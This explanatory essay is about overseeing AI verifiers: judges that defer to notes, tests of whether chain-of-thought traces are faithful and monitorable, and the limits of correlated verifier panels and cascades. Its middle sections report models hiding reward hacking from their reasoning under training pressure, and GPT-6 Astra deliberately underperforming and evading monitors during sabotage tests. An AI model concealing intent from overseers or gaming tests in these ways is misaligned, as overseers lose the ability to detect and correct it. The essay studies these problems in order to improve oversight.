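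Access to evidence did not prevent this. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, as the task required, but still marked the work as failed. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude models' harmful reversals, the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. False claims of failure were more damaging than false claims of success on four of the five datasets. A similar note on the firm's calculations might therefore raise the false-reject rate more than the false-accept rate.

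Instructing one judge to disregard earlier verdicts reduced its harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also reduced its helpful corrections from 30% to 12%. Suppose a judge is right about 90 of 100 calculations and then receives a note contradicting its verdict on each. Without the instruction, it would reverse about 16 correct verdicts and fix three wrong ones. With it, the judge would reverse four or five and fix one. Brown and colleagues would prefer judges that weigh a note against the evidence to judges that never see one. Until such judges exist, the firm can keep the notes away from the checker and have an engineer look at any disagreement afterwards.

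### Measuring human checkers

If an engineer makes the final decision, the firm needs to measure the engineer's error rates too. In Park and colleagues' experiment, 800 people each read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. They flagged 69.0% of explanations with contradictions and 66.3% of those with invented details, but only 39.4% of those with omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations.

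Hedged wording led people to flag errors more often, in 50.4% of explanations compared with 40.5% of those worded confidently. The more they agreed with a model's conclusion, the less likely they were to report an error in its reasoning, which resembles the models' answer confirmation bias. The participants were ordinary readers judging moral questions, so an engineer reading a load calculation might do much better.

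Professional experience does not guarantee this, however. McAleese and colleagues also tested paid reviewers with a median of five years' experience in the programming language. The reviewers spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code but caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than the AI critics did. The critics also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with a critic made fewer of these false reports than the critic alone and caught a similar number of real bugs. The firm could test its engineers the same way, by mixing calculations with known flaws into their normal work and recording how many they catch with and without the checker.

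## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A written calculation can be a sound argument even if the model didn't use it to find the answer. Suppose a model sizes a steel beam by recalling the section usually used for that span, then writes 100 steps to justify the choice. If the premises are true and every step is valid, the beam is still the right size. Likewise, a formal proof establishes its theorem however its author found it. An overseer who only wants to know whether this beam will hold can check the steps and ignore how the model found the answer.

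To learn the model's motives, or to predict what it will do with the next building, the overseer needs to know whether the written reasons produced the answer. Take the model that always chooses supplier A when another supplier's section would also do, and suppose its traces always give the reason that A's section is lighter. Every step may be true. If weight decided the choice, the model should switch when supplier B's section is lighter. If an unstated preference for A decided it, the model may find another reason to stay with A.

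### Faithfulness and monitorability

A trace is *faithful* if it reports the considerations that produced the answer. Complete faithfulness is probably unrealistic to expect. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that a model spreads its computation across many internal components, so a sequence of sentences describing it will leave things out.

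*Monitorability* is a weaker property. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) defines it, following earlier work, as how well an observer can pick out specific features of a model's behaviour, including whether it is going to do harm. If a trace mentions supplier A whenever a preference for A decided the choice, a reader can detect the preference, even if the trace omits how the model remembered the snow load and misdescribes how it added two figures. Overseers usually worry about a few specific kinds of behaviour, so monitorability is often all they need. But they have to establish it for each kind, because traces that reliably reveal favouritism may not show that a model is deliberately underperforming in tests.

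### Planting a hint

A common test of faithfulness plants an influence in the prompt and checks whether the trace mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava's version has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, chosen at random. For example, the hint might be that a Stanford professor favours that option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
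4. Have a judge decide whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The firm could run a similar test by adding a note that the client has always bought from supplier B. If the model switches to B and the trace mentions the note, the trace has disclosed that influence, though it might not disclose one that the model had learned to conceal. If the model switches to B and the trace doesn't mention the note, the trace has left out something that changed the answer, though the steps it does contain may also have contributed. If the note doesn't change the answer, the test gives no result.

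Researchers have used such tests since at least 2023. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 study by Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hints that had driven their answers, acknowledging some kinds as little as 25% of the time. When Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the traces left out the hint for every combination of model, question set and hint type. Nearly all left it out when the hint was metadata or a pattern of black squares marking the suggested option.

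*Lie to Me* (2026) reports better results for open-weight reasoning models, but the results depended heavily on the judge. A Claude Sonnet model classified 69.7% of the reasoning traces as faithful, while a pipeline that combined text patterns with another model classified 82.6% as faithful. For hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with people, the two judges' rates differed by 43 percentage points. A published faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's error rates.

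The result also depends on which text the judge reads. Reasoning models write *thinking tokens*, which serve as working notes, before they write an answer for the user. Both papers found that models often acknowledged a hint in their thinking tokens but not in their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* almost never found the reverse. The firm should therefore test the thinking tokens as well as the calculation that the model writes for the contractor.

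### Changing the steps

Another approach is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. The firm could raise the snow load at step 12 from 5 to 10 and let the model continue from there. If the model is using its written steps, it should choose a larger beam.

The crudest test replaces the whole reasoning trace with three dots. If the answer stays the same, the model could reach it without the trace, though it may still have used the trace when it was there. If the answer changes, the trace mattered, but not necessarily because of its content, since even meaningless text can help. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points when it answered without written reasoning. Changing what a step claims is therefore a better test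 of whether the content matters than deleting the trace.

A careless edit can mislead too. If an engineer changes the snow load and also adds a remark that the beam now looks too small, the answer may change because of the remark. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules to prevent this. Each edit must change exactly one claim, keep the rest of the trace fixed and give no clue to the expected answer. The tester records in advance which way the answer should move. A program, or two validators who did not write the edit, must approve it before anyone sees the model's response, so that testers can't keep only the edits that worked. With fewer than two approved edits, the method gives no verdict.

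To keep their test independent, Shukla and colleagues have a model from a different family read the edited trace and produce the answer. This limits the test's use to the firm, because it shows whether the text supports the answer but not whether the original model relied on the text. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that they measure agreement within the transcript and not the model's private computation. To test faithfulness, the firm has to let the original model continue from the edited trace.

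Even then, an unchanged answer could mean that the model did not use step 12, that it corrected the odd figure without recording the correction, or that the change was too small to require a different steel section. If the answer changes as predicted, the model used that step, but its choice of supplier A may still have depended on factors it never wrote down.

If the firm has access to the model's weights, it can also alter the model instead of the text. Zaman and Srivastava use a method in which a model is trained to unlearn the content of one step and then answers without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes, the model had information from that step in its parameters and used it. The method counts a whole trace as faithful if unlearning any single step changes the answer, which is a lenient standard for a calculation with 100 steps.

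### When the model has to reason in writing

Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations, attributes this to the transformer, the design used by nearly all leading language models. When a transformer produces a token, information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can return to an early one only through the text the model writes. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written reasoning, which serves as the model's working memory. People can usually read it because models learn from human language and tend to use words in the ordinary way.

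An evaluator can test whether a task is hard enough to require written reasoning by forbidding the model to write any. If the model then fails, it needed the written reasoning for at least part of the work. If it succeeds, the written reasoning may have been unnecessary.

The study of GPT-6 Astra applied this test to 37 sets of tasks to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, the time people take on tasks that the model gets right half the time. Without written reasoning, Astra's horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The same research project had earlier predicted 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten sets. To fit a curve, the study added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Without this assumption, the estimate was 2.5 hours. The UK's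 AI Security Institute reached a similar figure of 30 minutes, using only mathematics tasks.

If an engineer needs 20 minutes to size a simple beam, Astra might be able to size many such beams without written reasoning. The firm would have to test this on its own calculations, because without written reasoning Astra answered every arithmetic question correctly but solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles. Astra is more likely to need written reasoning for a beam that shares loads with its neighbours and takes an engineer a day to size.

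Even if a model has to write out the loads, it may not have to write out its motives. Always choosing supplier A takes a single comparison, which a model can easily make without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on a hard task, the trace might contain only the harmless reasoning and omit the incriminating part. They think many of the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, would require long planning, but they leave open whether all serious harms do.

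### The case for reading traces, and why it may not last

Korbak and colleagues' second argument is based on how developers train reasoning models. If training rewards only the final result, it puts no direct pressure on the trace to look good, so the trace may contain things that training would have discouraged in an answer. Models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. Traces have also exposed faulty evaluations, for example when a model identified the task as a test.

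Korbak and colleagues warn that this opportunity is fragile. Much heavier reinforcement learning on outcomes might make traces drift from readable English. Rewarding or penalising the traces directly could make them less faithful, and training the answers to look good could have a similar effect, because the same weights produce both. New architectures might let models reason at length without writing. They therefore ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that a code of practice in Europe turns this request into a filing with the EU's AI Office.

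In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning when instructed to, which suggested that they would also struggle to hide things in it. In April, METR, which evaluates AI models, fine-tuned four models on a small number of examples of following instructions about their reasoning. Their average success rate at following such instructions on unfamiliar tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, which is still low but shows that a little training can improve this ability.

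In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When pushed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, so the danger may lie mostly in tasks that need little reasoning. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Overall, Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

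The causes are not settled. OpenAI found in March that models' control over their reasoning fell with more training after the initial stage, but Pachocki and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found in November that reinforcement learning can increase this control. They also found better base models can do more without written reasoning. They call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

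### The Gemini 4 Argon incident

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) examines the effect of a training penalty for reward hacking (taking unintended shortcuts to the reward) that accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The evidence comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

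Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who saw only the drop in hacking terms might have concluded that the penalty was working.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and that the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects a 26% rise in hacks. The model would have mentioned 89 of the original 100 but not the other 11. By the end there would be 126 hacks, 80 of them mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The 61% drop is much larger because it is measured in words rather than hacks.

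The change also makes a clean trace less reassuring. A hypothetical monitor might catch every hack mentioned in the trace, miss all the others and never raise a false alarm. If 10% of solutions were hacks, 1.2% of the solutions the same monitor passed would be hacks at the beginning of training and 3.9% at the end.

Google also examined a comparable run in which it had hidden the model's thoughts. The model mentioned hacking about equally often throughout that run, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the earlier silence. The figures Cheng quotes don't show whether the pressure also caused the rise in hacking. The evidence comes from one small run, but it agrees with OpenAI's 2025 experiments, in which agents deliberately trained against a monitor learned to hide their intent.

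### Using step checks as training signals

Training a model on a step checker's verdicts also puts pressure on its written reasoning. Google's run penalised signs of hacking, whereas a process reward model favours steps that look valid, so the run doesn't prove that every reward for good steps leads to concealment. But in both cases, a model can get a higher reward by changing what it writes without changing how it chooses its answer. If a checker marks down "choose A because it is A", the model can learn to write a sentence about weight and still choose A.

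How much this matters depends on what the firm uses the trace for. Training can't make an invalid step valid, so if a checker reliably catches bad steps, the trace can still establish the beam size. But the trace is much weaker evidence about the model's motives, because training has favoured whatever wording the checker rates highly.

The firm's developer could try to keep both uses by having the model think freely and then write the calculation as a separate document. Training would reward the steps in the document without grading the thinking. This might not fully protect the thinking, since the same weights produce both texts. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out supervising the reasoning directly. It could make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. If it greatly improved a model's alignment and reduced monitorability only slightly,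 developers might reasonably choose it.

### What an incomplete trace can still reveal

Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers have concluded too much from hint tests, because a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They applied other tests to traces that had failed the hint test. Replacing the trace with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. When they used unlearning on the same model, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that mattered to the answer. Another model, Gemma, did better than Llama on the dots test but worse on the unlearning test, so the two tests measure different things.

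These results show that many of the traces contributed to the answer. They offer less assurance to an overseer worried about motives, because a trace can contribute to an answer without revealing why the model favoured it. In their own causal analysis, Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can affect the answer *through* a trace that never mentions it. For example, a model told that a professor prefers option B might start collecting arguments for B. Those arguments would then lead to the answer, but the reader wouldn't learn why the model collected them.

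Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* traces would acknowledge the hint. With 16 traces and the professor hint, this probability was nearly 90% for Gemma but below 50% for the other two models. For the metadata and black squares hints, extra traces made little difference. They take the increase as a sign of incompleteness, but some increase is inevitable. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would have an 89% chance of including at least one mention, and the traces that omitted it would be no more faithful than before.

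Repeated sampling could still be useful for monitoring. The firm could have the model size the same beam 16 times and search all the traces for signs that the supplier's name affected the choice. One mention would be enough to start an investigation, but finding none would be much weaker evidence that the name had no effect, since some influences almost never appear in writing.

The strongest evidence for reading incomplete traces is that monitors perform better when they can read them. In one test in the study of GPT-6 Astra, the model looked for sabotage in records of AI agents' work, with the threshold set to allow false alarms in 1.5% of cases. It caught 54% of the sabotage from the agents' actions alone and 99% when it could also read their reasoning. The benefit would shrink if agents learned to keep signs of sabotage out of their traces.

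### Predicting behaviour on new cases

A faithful trace explains one decision, and the model may reason differently about the next building. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes testing this by changing the task or the evidence and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as it should. The firm could rename the rooms on a drawing without changing their uses or loads, which shouldn't affect the beam. It could then turn an office into an archive, which should increase the floor load.

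The firm could also supply a corrected drawing halfway through a calculation. A model that responds to the evidence should revise only the steps that relied on the old drawing. Kim and Kim warn that a model might instead reach the right answer by making many fresh attempts, so the firm should fix the number of attempts in advance.

The firm can test for the suspected preference in the same way, without having to trust anything the model wrote. It can swap the suppliers' names on the two steel sections and leave everything else unchanged. If the model's choice follows the name and not the weight, the explanation in its traces was wrong.

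## Adding verifiers: how much their agreement shows

When one checker misses too many errors, the engineering firm can add more. It could have nine models vote on each load calculation and follow the majority, or send each calculation through several checkers in a row and keep only those that every checker accepts. Both methods work very well if the checkers make mistakes independently, but much less well if they tend to make the same ones.

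### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for voting goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. His theorem states that if voters err independently and each is right with the same probability, greater than one half, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows. If models err independently and each judges 80% of calculations correctly, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of nine 98.0%.

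Independence is a strong condition. If it holds, an overseer who learns that one model wrongly accepted a calculation has no more reason to think that another did too. It fails whenever some flaws are hard for every model to detect.

The theorem also implies that if *p* is below one half, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. Suppose each model has a 40% chance of noticing a missing wind load. Even if the models err independently, a majority of nine will notice it only 27% of the time. Models that judge 80% of all calculations correctly can still miss a particular kind of flaw more than half the time, and a majority vote then makes that flaw more likely to pass than a single check would.

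### How many votes a panel is worth

The *effective number of votes* is how many independent verifiers would carry the same information as a correlated panel. Let *k* be the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation between the errors of two judges, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. If a single vote has variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>, the average of *k* correlated votes has variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k*. The average of *n* independent votes has variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>/*n*. The two are equal when

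*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

With a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to 2.1 independent votes and a hundred are equivalent to 2.5. No panel with that correlation can exceed 1/*ρ*, or 2.5 independent votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was natural-language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as the correct answer.

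The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli also simulated a panel in which each model kept its own pattern of errors at each level of difficulty but voted independently. That panel would have been right about 94% of the time.

Unanimity among the models was also weaker evidence than unanimity among equally accurate independent voters, who would almost never all agree on a wrong label. All nine models gave the same label on 319 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong, for an accuracy of 90.9%. Changing the prompt or the randomness of the models' answers made almost no difference. Having the models reason in writing before they answered gave slightly worse results, with 1.94 effective votes and 69.2% accuracy.

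The main weakness of this study is that it treats the most common human label as correct. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and on those the most common label may be only one of several reasonable readings. Models that share a different reasonable reading would then count as sharing an error. But this can't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. On a separate task with fixed answers, choosing the better of two responses, it was worth 1.99.

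The models were also older than today's best, though more accurate models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often.

### When a panel beats its best member

A panel of correlated judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges decide whether the text of a product listing supported a stated fact, such as the colour of a laptop stand. The judges were seven models from different families, each with three prompts. Their average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. But their majority vote was right about 95% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

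That comparison favours the panel to some extent. A program wrote the listings and their intended labels, and the researchers accepted a label without review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it. They accepted 88.9% of the labels this way, and in those cases the panel automatically counted as right and any dissenting judge as wrong. An expert later audited 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12, all from split votes. This implies that about 2% of all the labels were wrong because the panel and the program had made the same mistake. The panel's lead would disappear only if the best judge had been right on roughly 70% of those, so the lead is probably real but smaller than it looks.

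The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous labels in the audit. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound on the error rate of unanimous verdicts is 3%, well below the 9.1% in Kohli's study. The same degree of agreement can therefore justify quite different confidence on different tasks.

The effective number of votes does not predict whether a panel will beat its best member, since it was similar in both studies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports on a third panel, of 15 models, whose majority answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option and outvoted the others.

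Some strong models make fairly different mistakes. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models check whether long research reports and records of coding agents' work met specific requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding records. If overlap means the errors two models have in common as a percentage of all the errors either made, independent errors at these models' error rates would overlap by roughly 4% and 7%. The measured figures would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.25, which is lower than Kohli's 0.39.

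### Where one different vote helps

A single vote can change a majority decision only when the panel is closely divided. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) studied seven language models that judged whether 3,241 computer programs were correct, and replaced one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. When the vote was 4–3, which happened 16.2% of the time, the replacement raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. In two other set-ups, the gains on one-vote margins were 10.4 and 23.3 points. When the margin was wider, the gain was zero, because changing one vote can't reverse a 5–2 decision.

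The effective number of votes fell slightly, from 2.61 to 2.57, even though the panel's overall accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. Averaging over all the programs hid a large benefit in a small part of them. The firm could likewise reserve an expensive check, such as an engineer's review, for calculations on which its models are closely divided.

However, this would leave most of the panel's mistakes in place, because 370 of its 569 errors came from votes with a wider margin. The panel was also a poor choice, since the best single judge was right 87.2% of the time and the tests alone 87.6%. The tests had an advantage in this comparison because they were drawn from the full set that a program had to pass for Shu to count it as correct.

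### What pairwise correlation leaves out

The correlation between pairs of checkers does not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three checkers examine four flawed calculations, each checker misses two of the four, and each pair of checkers has exactly one miss in common. Two quite different patterns fit this description:

| Flawed calculation | Checkers that miss it, pattern 1 | Checkers that miss it, pattern 2 |
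|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

The pairwise correlation is zero in both patterns. If the firm requires all three checkers to accept a calculation, one flawed calculation gets through in pattern 1 and none in pattern 2. If the firm follows the majority, one still gets through in pattern 1, but three get through in pattern 2.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found a gap of this kind among real models. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that they would all fail on 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the estimate is imprecise, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval (3.0% to 8.1%) is above the prediction.

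A method that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by choosing a model for each question, cannot be right on a problem that every model gets wrong. If all the models are wrong on 5.2% of problems, the method can be right on at most 94.8%.

### Why later checks catch less

When checkers work in series, a calculation has to pass all of them. If each one independently accepts 30% of flawed calculations, two together accept 9% and three accept 2.7%. But some flaws are harder to see than others, so the flawed calculations that reach the second checker tend to have harder flaws than a random sample would.

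Suppose there are 1,000 flawed calculations. Half have an obvious flaw that a checker misses 10% of the time, and half have a subtle one that it misses 50% of the time, so the average miss rate is 30%. The first checker passes 50 calculations with obvious flaws and 250 with subtle ones. A second, equally good checker then reviews those 300 and passes 5 of the 50 and 125 of the 250, for a total of 130. If the two checkers' misses were independent, we would expect only 90 to pass both. The second checker misses 43% of the flawed calculations it receives, compared with 30% for the first.

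This happens whenever the difficulty of flaws varies. Let *α* be the chance that a particular flawed calculation passes one check, and write E for the average over all flawed calculations. A share E[*α*] passes the first check and a share E[*α*<sup>2</sup>] passes both. Among the calculations that passed the first check, the share that passes the second is therefore

E[*α*<sup>2</sup>] / E[*α*].

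The variance of *α* is E[*α*<sup>2</sup>] − E[*α*]<sup>2</sup>, which is never negative, so this ratio is at least E[*α*]. The two are equal only if every flaw is equally hard to see. The same argument applies at each later check, so the miss rate keeps rising as verifiers catch the easier flaws.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how much difference this makes. In the example below, half the answers are wrong at the start. Each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average and never rejects a right one, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

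| Checks passed | Right answers among those accepted, if checks were independent | Right answers among those accepted, with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, an overseer who assumed the checks were independent would expect about one wrong answer in 400, but the true figure would be about one in 21. Both figures come from a mathematical model, not from measurements. Han tested the method only on synthetic data, and the correlation of 0.3 is an assumption.

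Further checks can do harm if they also reject right answers. In another of Han's examples, each check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of right answers among those accepted rises to 78.7% after five checks, then falls to 62.3% after twenty, when only about 1% of right answers have passed every check. The share falls because a small group of wrong answers gets through nearly every time, while few right answers are clear enough to do the same.

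### The limit set by blind spots

A *blind spot* is a kind of error that a verifier, or a whole family of verifiers, always accepts. Adding more checkers from that family can remove every other error but not these. If a share *g* of answers are right at the start, a share *b* of the wrong ones fall in the blind spot and the checkers never reject a right answer, then the share of right answers among those accepted can never exceed

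*g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*)*b*).

With half the answers wrong and a blind spot covering 10% of them, the ceiling is 91%, however many checks the answers pass.

One checker that misses 10% of bad steps leaves an error in 4.9% of the load calculations it accepts. Adding a second checker whose misses are independent of the first's would cut this to 0.5%.

Now suppose that neither checker can detect 5% of bad steps, perhaps because both misread the same table in the building code. Each checker still misses 10% overall, which means it misses about 5.3% of the remaining bad steps. If the checkers err independently on those, they both miss 0.3% of them, and together they miss 5.3% of all bad steps. The share of accepted calculations with an error falls only to 2.6%. The firm would have about 16 flawed calculations among the 622 it accepts, instead of the three among 609 it expected. Adding more checkers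 from the same family could not bring the share below 2.5%.

Each checker misses 10% of bad steps whether or not the two share a blind spot, so separate tests would not reveal one. The firm can detect it only by testing both checkers on the same steps.

The risk is greatest when the checker comes from the same family as the model that wrote the calculation. Han cites a 2025 study by Ken Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

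### Repeated samples from one model

The easiest way to get more votes is to ask one model the same question several times. Its answers vary because language models choose words partly at random. Majority voting helps when the model is usually, but not always, right about an item. If a checker accepts a particular step 70% of the time, a majority of nine samples will accept it 90% of the time, whether the step is sound or bad.

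Voting over samples therefore makes the model's verdicts more stable without correcting its consistent errors. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, votes beyond the first three to five added little benefit.

Strong agreement between samples is also an unreliable sign that an answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples on hard science questions and competition mathematics. In one set of results on the science questions, the samples agreed strongly in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Confident errors also tended to recur across models from different providers.

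For the firm, repeated sampling would catch a checker's occasional slip in adding two figures, but it would be unlikely to catch a snow load taken from the wrong row of the table if the checker reads the table the same way each time. A panel of different models has a better chance of catching that error. Chen found that an ensemble with less correlated errors did better than repeated use of one model of similar quality.

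### Verifiers that confer

Checkers that discuss a calculation might correct one another or talk one another into an error. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight small models revise their beliefs. In each of 73,080 exchanges, a model started with a given degree of belief in a claim, saw another agent's position, and gave a revised estimate. Some claims were common myths, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory.

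Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. With four of the eight models, the population became confident in false claims, regardless of which agents could communicate with which. This happened because each round of discussion slightly raised the average belief in the false claim. At one percentage point per round, a group that starts at 30% would reach 90% after 60 rounds without any agent supplying evidence.

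The models had 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones, so the result may not hold for a discussion between strong checkers. But the AI judges in Brown and colleagues' experiment also gave up correct verdicts after reading that an expert disagreed. Debate reduces this danger by assigning one model to oppose the answer.

If the firm wants its checkers to confer, it should record their separate verdicts first. Nine matching verdicts after a discussion may reflect one checker's opinion that the other eight then adopted.

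### Making errors less alike

The evidence is mixed on how much it helps to use models from different developers. In Scarinci and colleagues' panel, the correlation between two judges was 0.53 if they used the same model and 0.34 if they used different ones. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. In Kohli's panel, model family made much less difference, and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

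Even when errors become less correlated, the number of shared errors may hardly change. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that explains why. If two checkers accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

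If one checker accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. If the first checker also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, both will accept 5%, ten times as many. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, both will accept 2.5%.

Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 15 open models in five families, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. This is partly because the first term of the formula depends only on the checkers' accuracy. An overseer who chooses a less accurate checker for variety can lose as much on that term as they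 gain from the lower correlation.

Suppose the firm's current checker misses 10% of bad steps. The firm could add a second checker that also misses 10%, whose misses have a correlation of 0.2 with the current checker's, or one that misses 4%, with a correlation of 0.4. Either pair would jointly miss about 2.8% of bad steps, so the firm has no reason to prefer the less correlated checker unless it catches a specific kind of error that the current one misses.

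A tool can supply different evidence as well as a different opinion. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested ways of detecting false citations in scientific papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its own caught 91.6% of them and wrongly flagged 16.1% of valid citations. When a rule-based program first compared each citation with bibliographic databases and passed only the uncertain ones to the model, the combination caught 99.0% and wrongly flagged 3.7%. Kim and colleagues regard the combined result as an upper bound, because they developed the program alongside the test.

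How the tool and the model work together also matters. When GPT-5.1 could decide whether to call the program, it wrongly flagged 47.0% of valid citations, compared with 3.9% when the program ran first. According to Kim and colleagues, models with access to databases tended to flag a citation as soon as one search found no match. The firm could similarly have a program recalculate every sum and look up every snow load, and use a model only for the steps the program can't settle.

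Formal checks give more assurance than agreement among verifiers, but only against errors of inference. If every checker works from a drawing with the wrong room label, a formal proof based on that drawing will have the same error.

People probably have different blind spots from models. In Sun and colleagues' study, adults were much less likely than most of the models to accept flawed reasoning because it led to a right answer. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But this comparison favours people, because the most common human label was treated as correct, so a mistake that most people made would not have been counted as a mistake. People can also share a model's weakness. Park and colleagues' participants missed most omissions, so an engineer may not be a reliable backup for a model that overlooks missing loads.

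### Measuring whether the errors differ

The direct test is to run both checkers on the same bad steps and count how many both miss. Han stresses that these should be errors made by the model whose work needs checking. Suppose engineers have identified 200 bad steps in the firm's calculations, and each checker misses 20. If the misses are independent, both checkers should miss about two of the same steps. With the blind spot described above, they would both miss 10 or 11. The second checker would then miss more than half of the steps the first one missed, though it misses only 10% of bad steps overall.

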